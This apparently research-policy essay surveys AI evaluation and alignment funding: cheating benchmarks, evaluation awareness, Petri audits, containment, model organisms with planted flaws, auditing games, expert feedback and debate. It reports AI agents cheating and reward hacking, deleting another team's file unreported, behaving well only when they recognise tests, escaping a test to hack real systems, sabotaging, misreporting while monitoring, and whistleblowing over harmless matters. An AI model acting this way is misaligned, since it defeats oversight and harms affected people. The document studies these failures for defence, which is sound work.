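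Tests of how models tend to behave may stay useful longer than tests of what they can do, because an agent may cheat on easy tasks as well as hard ones. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios across 11 environments for each model. It repeats each scenario variant five times because an agent may behave well once and badly the next time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

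The results vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers' own reports rarely allow such comparisons because each company chooses different tests and conditions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and publishes every result.

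Even a good collection of tests needs constant replacement, at least for testing capabilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* predicts that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. A funder would therefore do better to pay for a permanent staff to make new tests than for one enormous library of existing ones.

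### Who would otherwise pay

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA points out. Developers have commercial reasons to test their products, but less reason to fund tests that rivals can use or to publish unflattering results. Independent testers have too few people to fill the gap. METR warns that its limited capacity leaves some notable models unmeasured, and at one point in 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples.

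Gray Swan, a private company, complicates this argument because it has tested dozens of released models and published the results online for free. The publicity may well repay the expense. Where anyone can buy access to a model and the tests are cheap, companies and nonprofits can do much of the testing without a large public programme.

Outside evaluators are in a weaker position when they need confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers must therefore take much of the assessment on trust. A government body with secure premises and a legal right of access could see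 such evidence without depending on the company's goodwill, although the public still could not check it.

Public money is best justified for privileged access, secure facilities and shared software. A few more institutes of AISI's size would cost a few hundred million dollars a year, which meets the lower definition of a megaproject. It is hard to see how testing could use tens of billions well.

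### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how the model behaves. Artificial situations contain clues, such as an implausible company name, unusually tidy files, or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. In the shop example, an impossible repair beside an unprotected check might be enough for the model to recognize the test.

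*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. Newer, more capable models probably do better.

A model that can tell tests from real use may still behave the same way in both. Anthropic examined whether recognising tests affects behaviour in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025. In about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, the model said that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. At least part of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to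 have depended on recognising them.

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, q₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test, and q₀ its rate when it does not. Then

measured rate = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested. Tests would show a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use is 1%, ten times as high. Running a million more tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1%.

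Many test runs can show that bad behaviour is rare under test conditions. If n independent runs contain no bad behaviour, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 30,000 clean runs would suggest a rate below one in 10,000. But a model that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently after release, so that bound may no longer apply.

More realistic tests may help. Researchers can build them from records of real work, or give an agent a full copy of a working company's systems instead of a few invented files. This takes money and skilled labour. But a capable model may notice details its testers overlooked, and a model can recognise a test without revealing this in what it writes. In its funding agenda, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, AISI asks for research on how accurately models can tell whether they are in training, under evaluation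 or in real use.

### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing AI models, in October 2025. Two other models, an auditor and a judge, do much of the testing work that people would otherwise do.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. It might ask whether the model under test would hide its own mistake from a manager.
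2. The auditor plans the scenario and writes the background instructions for the model under test, along with any tools it will have.
3. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the tools. If the model asks to read an email, the auditor writes the email.
4. After each reply, the auditor chooses its next move. It can apply more pressure, change direction, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
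5. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests.
6. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts, check the judge's scores and write better seed instructions.

A fixed question can show how a model responds at the start of a conversation. Petri can also find problems that appear only after many turns, such as a model that refuses a request twice and then gives in. In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report a company to outsiders even when its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models seemed to be following the outline of a familiar story more than weighing the harm, which a test limited to serious crimes might not have revealed.

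Petri can run thousands of audits at the same time, so a large computing budget would produce an enormous number of transcripts. It would do less to correct the judge's mistakes, which tend to repeat across transcripts. The auditor can also reveal that the scenario is a test by inventing an email or file that doesn't fit it. Anthropic later added a realism check, but that also relies on a model's judgement.

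### Keeping agents inside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. InternetUA describes the agents as looking for answers to the evaluation, while METR concluded that most seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

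The next cases came from AISI's own evaluations, during which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations", according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 5, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) also describes deceptive behaviour by the agents. AISI has more money and technical staff than any comparable government body, so other testers have little reason to assume their own arrangements are safe.

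Anthropic disclosed four further incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested, but in these incidents that belief led models to behave recklessly.

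Containment therefore needs serious engineering. Testers have to assume that any single barrier may fail, watch agents while they work, and give someone the authority to stop a run immediately. Cutting off the internet makes an environment safer but less realistic, so researchers learn less about ordinary use and the model has another clue that it is being tested. Building convincing copies of outside services solves part of this problem, but it is expensive.

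The need for containment grows with the number of tests. If each run had a one-in-100,000 chance of affecting an outside system, a programme of 1,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of an incident, and a million runs would cause ten incidents on average. This makes the nine-figure sum that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for a secure American centre look more reasonable. Containment is also a good use of a large budget, because specialists can attack an environment to find its weaknesses, and many laboratories can reuse a design that withstands the attacks.

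### From measuring cheating to removing it

A developer that learns from an accurate evaluation that its agent cheats in 8% of runs still has to find training that makes the agent stop. Further evaluations can show which attempts work. In its agenda, AISI asks for tests that could guide research on scalable oversight, which covers methods for people to judge, with AI's help, work they could not judge alone. One suggestion is to hide some of an agent's actions from its judge, to imitate the position of a person supervising an expert.

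Using a test directly in training can make the test useless. Suppose that, to reduce cheating, a monitor watches a model during training and lowers the model's score for each cheat it detects. Training then also rewards the cheats that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor which works well at first may therefore later fail to detect cheating. The measured rate of cheating then falls, even though the model may be cheating as often as before.

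Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent cheats that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used small models and simple monitors. On a frontier model, researchers would also need an independent way to know which cheats the monitor had missed, which is much easier when they have planted the flaw themselves.

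## Model organisms made in quantity

Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals. Researchers could, for example, train the shop owner's agent to delete failing checks only when the user mentions a deadline. They could then give the agent to auditors without explanation and count how many find the flaw.

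A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that tests a model, whereas an organism tests the auditor or the auditor's tools. In an ordinary red-team exercise, people attack a model to find its flaws. If they find none, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or they missed something. A naturally misaligned model picked up its flaw in ordinary training. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of models that answer confidently when they don't know. Nobody has a full list of such a model's flaws, so nobody can grade an audit of it with certainty.

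Organisms also differ in purpose, as *Three types of model organism* points out. Researchers build worst-case organisms with a flaw that is as hard as possible to find or remove, to see where safety methods fail. Natural organisms show that a flaw can plausibly emerge from realistic training. Constructed organisms simply contain the flaw that someone wants to study. Most large collections so far consist of constructed organisms.

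### How researchers make and check one

1. Researchers choose a flaw specific enough for a judge to recognise, such as inventing citations on one subject.
2. They train it into an existing model, using either examples of the behaviour or documents that describe the model as behaving that way.
3. They check that the model shows the flaw when it should, rarely shows it otherwise, and has kept its other abilities. A control model helps here. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) paired each of its five organisms with a model trained on the same prompts but with sound answers.
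4. They hide the flaw's identity from the auditors, and may mix in sound models so that auditors can't assume every model has something wrong with it.
5. Auditors investigate within a fixed limit and submit their guesses, which a judge compares with the truth.

Many organisms simply admit their flaw when an auditor asks. Researchers who want a harder test therefore add a round of training against confession.

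### Auditing games

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit. It trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade answers during post-training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that methods from this audit informed Anthropic's later audits of its own products, and they released a copy of the model organism for others to use.

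People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

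A later game used much more capable models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two without that training. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the evidence, and he identified all five models correctly.

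The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. More transcripts would not have helped. The test was also fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

### AuditBench

Five models are too few to compare many tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 by training each of 14 flaws into a model with 70 billion weights in four different ways. The flaws include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing programs that just return the expected test results. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the flaw, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

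The investigator repeated each audit 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, which comes to 11,648 audits. These are the success rates for some of them:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
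| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. When researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads. The investigator also left useful tools unused. It didn't use the basic version of text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

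How an organism was trained also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

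### A collection of 720 models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made a much larger collection of much simpler organisms. Each has two billion weights and applies a hidden rule to ten facts to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone should buy a car. The team trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, three kinds of explanation and four levels of complexity, or 720 in all. Some explain their rule truthfully, some give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining themselves.

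An investigator saw ten decisions by a model and tried to predict others. When the model was truthful, asking it for an explanation raised the investigator's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, and no tool for reading the model's internals did better. When the model's explanations were false, asking for them lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%. The best internal tool, which traces how much each fact contributes to the answer, improved accuracy by about four points when explanations were false and five when there were none. Most of the other internal tools added almost nothing.

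Because the correct rule is known, a computer can score any new auditing method on Pando. The team had an AI agent search for better methods, and it tried 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600. It improved on the best existing method by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. A library of organisms turns part of auditing research into a task that can be scored automatically, so AI agents can make thousands of attempts at it, though this doesn't guarantee a new idea.

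### The case for making many

Researchers who test a tool on only a few organisms may build one that works only on those. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes an earlier project whose organiser wanted a diverse "zoo" of deceptive models after reading many interpretability papers and wondering what problem they helped to solve.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, provide the strongest evidence for building a variety of model organisms. They used seven methods to train three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how easily a tool could detect a quirk depended heavily on the training method, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk and the base model.

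They then trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of models with the quirks. Using one tool, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, an investigator identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time on the originals but only 16.3% on the imitators. A tool could therefore look more than twice as good just because its developers had tested it on the originals.

AuditBench's results also depend on how the organisms were trained. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the average by more than three percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of organism most resembles a dangerous future model, so it makes sense to test on many kinds.

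Production is also easy to automate. AI models wrote the training material for AuditBench, searched for prompts that elicited confessions from the organisms, and judged the results. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), from another team, repeated the two-stage process for four of the flaws. For Pando, 88–92% of ordinary training runs passed the quality check, so a thousand usable models of that kind would take about 1,090 to 1,140 attempts.

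Other researchers can use the same organisms for different purposes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used four families of induced flaws to examine whether a training method reduces or increases misalignment. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used AuditBench to test ways of comparing a model with its original version, and found large improvements on the document-trained models.

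### Damage from planting a flaw

The main objection to industrial production is that planted flaws may differ from those that arise in training. Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model, and a tool may then detect the damage instead of the flaw. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that almost every organism it tested had less coherent preferences than the model it was made from. The AuditBench training documents describe a fictional model called PRISM-4. When Arcadia gave ordinary prompts to smaller, document-trained versions of the AuditBench models, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt.

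One of AuditBench's creators replied that its main results came from the larger models, and that the smaller ones had learned their flaws without the usual reasoning step, which probably explained much of the damage. Another reader thought most of the evidence was weak, because a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that more natural organisms would make better tests of auditing. A third reported that a tool for bringing out leaked training material found 73% of AuditBench's flaws on average. That high score may mean very little, because a future model that conceals its aims probably won't leak them this way.

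Some of the damage is avoidable. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reviewed eleven earlier studies and found that all of them had measured how often the flaw appeared, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. When they tested 80 of the Pando models, conversation scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on single examples, recovered much of the loss. They also suggest blending the flawed model's weights with the original's:

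W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the flawed one, and q is the share taken from W₁. A lower q repairs more damage but weakens the flaw. The repairs matter for auditing because one simple tool for reading a model's internals worked better on the less damaged organisms. Since damage can make a tool look worse as well as better, a large producer would need to measure the damage in every model it releases.

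Even an undamaged organism might have the wrong kind of flaw. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour need stronger evidence before they guide decisions on deployment or regulation, partly because the concepts are ambiguous. If nobody can say exactly what makes a model deceptive, a factory could produce a thousand organisms that don't show the deception researchers want to study.

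### Flaws that nobody planted

Real incidents offer a partial check. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the misbehaviour at each of four steps in the July break-in at Hugging Face, using GLM 5.2, an ordinary model with no added flaw. An automated auditor built on Petri invented situations to bring out each behaviour and succeeded for all four, though some took far more attempts than others. This shows that automated audits can find flaws that nobody planted, but the auditor had a description of the behaviour it was looking for, and working out what to look for is the hard part of an auditing game.

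Anthropic's sabotage game accidentally revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. One of the two supposedly sound models gave a false and misleading report while monitoring another AI. An auditor who correctly reported this would have been marked wrong under the answer key. AuditBench has the same problem because it leaves the base model's existing quirks in place.

In emergent misalignment, researchers train a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, and it starts to misbehave in unrelated situations too. The broader misbehaviour arises without researchers training for it, so these model organisms are probably closer to what might go wrong at an AI company than models trained directly on the behaviour researchers want to detect.

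A more direct test would rank a dozen auditing tools on planted flaws, rank them again on flaws that developers had found by accident in their own models, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings agreed closely, cheap model organisms could stand in for models with real flaws. Otherwise, even a thousand organisms would only allow a very precise measurement of how well the tools find planted flaws.

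### Small and large models

The biggest collections use the smallest models. Pando's models have two billion weights, and those in the Model Organism Lottery have about one billion, a size that Szablewski and colleagues consider probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception. Rankings of the training methods differed even between two base models of about the same size, so results are unlikely to carry over reliably to a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

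Small organisms are still useful for ruling tools out. If a tool can't recover a simple yes-or-no rule from a two-billion-weight model, it is unlikely to uncover a subtle aim in a frontier model. A tool that does well on small organisms needs another test on large ones.

### The cost of a thousand organisms

A public library of 1,000 model organisms could contain 50 flaws in 20 versions each, or 200 flaws in five versions each. The second plan provides more evidence because versions of the same flaw tend to give similar results. If results for any two versions of the same flaw have a correlation of 0.5, and different flaws are independent, the formula for overlapping studies gives the equivalent of about 95 independent cases for the first plan and about 333 for the second. The five versions of each flaw should cover small, medium and large base models and several training methods.

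The library would also need a sealed section for final tests. It should keep about a third of the flaws, and at least one training method, secret. If it sealed only different versions of public flaws, developers could still tune their tools to those flaws. Auditors could run their tools on the sealed models through the library's computers, without downloading the models. Dangerous model organisms would need the same protection, but anyone could download the rest.

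Training is cheap. It takes roughly six calculations per weight for each word fragment. When AuditBench used documents to train a flaw into a model, it used 40,000 of them. If they average 1,000 fragments each, training a model with 70 billion weights takes 6 × 70 billion × 40 million, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second would finish in about 12 hours, at a cost of $35 if it rents for $3 an hour. Having a strong AI model write the documents would cost about $600 at $15 per million fragments. Storing a thousand models of this size would take 140 terabytes and cost about $34,000 a year at $20 per terabyte a month.

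Most of the money would go on people, checking and access. The estimate below uses round assumptions, not price quotations.

| Item | Assumptions | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking flaws | 200 flaws, 100–500 specialist hours each, $150 an hour | $3 million | $15 million |
| Training material, training, controls and failed attempts | $2,000–20,000 per organism | $2 million | $20 million |
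| Automated audits for comparison | 200 per organism, $5–50 each | $1 million | $10 million |
| Computers for outside auditors | 64–256 chips all year, $3 an hour each | $1.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Permanent staff | 10–30 people, $300,000 each | $3 million | $9 million |
| First year | | $10.7 million | $60.7 million |

The library would need regular renewal, because base models become outdated and tool developers gradually learn the public flaws. If a third of the organisms were replaced every year, each later year would cost between $7 million and $31 million, and the five-year total would be between $38 million and $184 million. Even the high figure is below the usual threshold for a megaproject. Making ten thousand organisms would cost more, but researchers might run out of distinct flaws long before they ran out of money. AuditBench has only 14 flaws, and devising 200 that differ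 in important ways is partly conceptual work.

A larger budget might do more good if it paid to make the organisms more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed a quirk into a small model's original post-training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made the quirk harder to detect. Doing this to frontier models would require the developers' cooperation and a new post-training run for each organism. If a run costs $1–10 million, 50 organisms would cost $50–500 million. But in the small-model experiments, some of the cheap imitators were at least as hard to detect as the models with realistic training. A funder should find out whether that also holds for large models before paying for realistic training.

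## Expert feedback as a shared resource

Auditors of a model organism can check their guesses against an answer key. Developers who train models for real work rarely have one, so they ask people which answers are better. Suppose the shop owner's agent writes two reports on the broken checkout page. In report A, the agent admits that it couldn't find the fault. In report B, it says that every check now passes but doesn't mention that it deleted one. Most shop owners would probably prefer B. A programmer who looked through the changed files would prefer A, and training on that preference would make the agent more honest.

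A public programme could pay programmers, doctors, lawyers and scientists for many such judgements and share them with everyone who works on alignment.

### From judgements to training

The usual method begins with paired comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Nobody could read every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It assigns each answer a number r, called the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the rewards of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

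P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose an untrained reward model gives report A a reward of 0.2 and report B a reward of 1.2. It then predicts that a programmer will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. If the programmer does prefer A, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or about 1.3. If the model had predicted 73%, the penalty would have been only 0.3. Fitting adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons, so A's reward rises relative to B's.

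If 80 out of 100 programmers prefer report A to report B, the best-fitting difference between their rewards is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If 80 out of 100 also prefer B to a third report C, the difference in reward between A and C is about 2.77, and the formula predicts that 94% would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

Developers then train the original model to produce answers with a high reward. They usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour, so the model maximises

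r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) and trains the model directly on the comparisons.

Either way, the model learns to do what the judges reward, even when they are mistaken. If 80 of 100 shop owners prefer report B, the model learns to delete checks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring.

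### What expert judgement costs

Pay for training AI varies widely. *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from the recruiter Mercor, gives an average of $31 an hour in early 2026 and a range from $12 to over $200. Mercor's own experts average $86, according to Fortune (2026). *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, by gadallon, collects job listings that offered $60–80 an hour to biologists with doctorates, $150 to finance experts and $200 to physicians. Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor charges, according to the investment research firm Sacra, so an expert who earns $86 an hour costs the customer roughly $130.

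A preference label records which of two answers someone prefers, and is the cheapest kind of feedback. Crowdworkers' labels cost about $1.30–1.55 each, according to *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), and a model can write two answers and label them for one or two cents. Lawyers' judgements cost more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 judgements from 51 lawyers, about half of them preferences and half scores, and valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement.

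The chipmaker NVIDIA has published three large sets of ratings and preferences. *HelpSteer* (2023) has 37,120 samples from about 200 people, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) has 21,362 from about 1,000. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each comparison, and those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree. NVIDIA did not publish what it paid. If four people spent ten minutes on each comparison at $31 an hour, the labour would have cost about $840,000.

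Researchers learn more from grading against a rubric, because a specialist first lists what a good answer must contain and then checks each item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, and calls the cost of such work prohibitive. The cost is prohibitive for most university departments, but hardly for a government. If each criterion took five minutes at $200 an hour, the full set would have cost about $810,000, or $160 a conversation.

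Applying a rubric can also be expensive. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had ten annotators with doctoral-level training check 12 long research reports against an average of 308 criteria each. Two people labelled every criterion and a third settled disagreements. At two minutes a label and $130 an hour, the first two labels alone would cost nearly $2,700 a report, while a model did the same job for 27 cents.

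In step-by-step error marking, a specialist marks the first wrong step in a solution, so training can discourage that step and keep the good ones. Spending an hour of the specialist's time on a 40-step solution would cost about $130, or $3 a step. Margin comments on longer documents serve a similar purpose, but open collections of them are tiny. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) used one with 192 comments on 12 research proposals.

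The fourth kind of feedback records how an expert supervises AI work with help from another AI. It would include what the expert saw, which of the assisting AI's warnings the expert believed, and whether the final verdict was right. A two-hour session would cost about $260, close to what OpenAI has paid for a written answer to a doctoral-level question. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour writing these answers and spent about two hours on each.

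Paying for expert feedback can clearly use up a large budget. According to Fortune, Mercor pays its experts about $2 million a day. At that rate, a public programme with $100 million could pay those experts for 50 days.

### The public-good argument

The argument for public funding is that a dataset costs almost nothing to copy, so it makes sense to pay for it once and share it. Companies instead keep their feedback private because it gives them an advantage over competitors. As a result, each company pays for similar data, and outside researchers get none of it.

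Copying expert feedback works well. NVIDIA's licence allows anyone to use HelpSteer3, even commercially. *Rubricon* (2026) tested automatically written rubrics against HealthBench's criteria and against a set of human preferences partly drawn from HelpSteer3. Test data is the exception, because part of it would have to stay secret, like the sealed section of a model organism library.

Companies also largely keep their data private. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, learned from over 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. That is about 35 times as many as HelpSteer3 contains. But OpenAI released HealthBench for free use, and NVIDIA has a reason to give data away because it sells chips to people who train models.

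The weakest step in the argument is the inference that alignment needs more expert feedback because too little is shared. Most expert feedback makes models more useful, and companies already pay for that. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 beat the previous best by about ten percentage points on two standard tests, and developers can use them to train better coding and science assistants. OpenAI used its doctoral-level answers to help models answer similar questions from customers. A government that bought more data of this kind would mostly be covering AI companies' costs, and might also speed up the development of more capable models.

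Training on feedback can even make a model less aligned. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected 68,371 ratings of model answers from 1,500 people around the world. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on these ratings by direct preference optimisation and invited 530 of the same people to try these and an ordinary model without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the models trained on the ratings, but the training had also made those models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

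The public-good argument is much stronger for data on how supervision fails. A company gains little commercially from publishing cases where its experts approved bad work, but anyone designing an oversight method needs such cases.

### Debate

Scalable oversight is difficult because AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a solution, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

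Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which human and model judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate, at least when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants caused many of the human judges' mistakes by obscuring the evidence. But in several of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. When judges had all the information from the start, debate helped much less.

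Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the wider topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, each defending one of the statements in at most 100 words per round, and the judges chose again.

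Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

These results are encouraging but modest. After a debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More confident verdicts were more accurate. About a quarter of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were correct. Developers could perhaps train only on confident verdicts, but they would then learn nothing from the hardest cases.

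Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Results from AI judges therefore can't simply replace experiments on people.

Experts could improve this research by supplying harder questions with reliable answers. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. Experts could also act as judges, to show whether debate still helps someone who already knows the field. Neither would cost much, since an hour each from 500 specialists would come to about $65,000.

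### AI-assisted critique

In a simpler method, an AI critic looks for flaws in an answer and the judge sees its critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that such critiques have helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, but that critics sometimes invent mistakes.

Their own experiments tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker AI judge on 1,096 programming and logic problems with checkable answers. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. The judges became less likely to approve wrong answers, which is a more dangerous mistake in training than rejecting right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the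 judge checked their objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

Both conditions also matter for human experts. A radiologist may gain nothing from a critic that knows less about scans, and a tired radiologist may accept the critic's objections without checking them. Researchers could learn how often this happens from records of experts working with critics, but not from code and logic problems.

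Google DeepMind has gone further and used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the solution is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes out of eight favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

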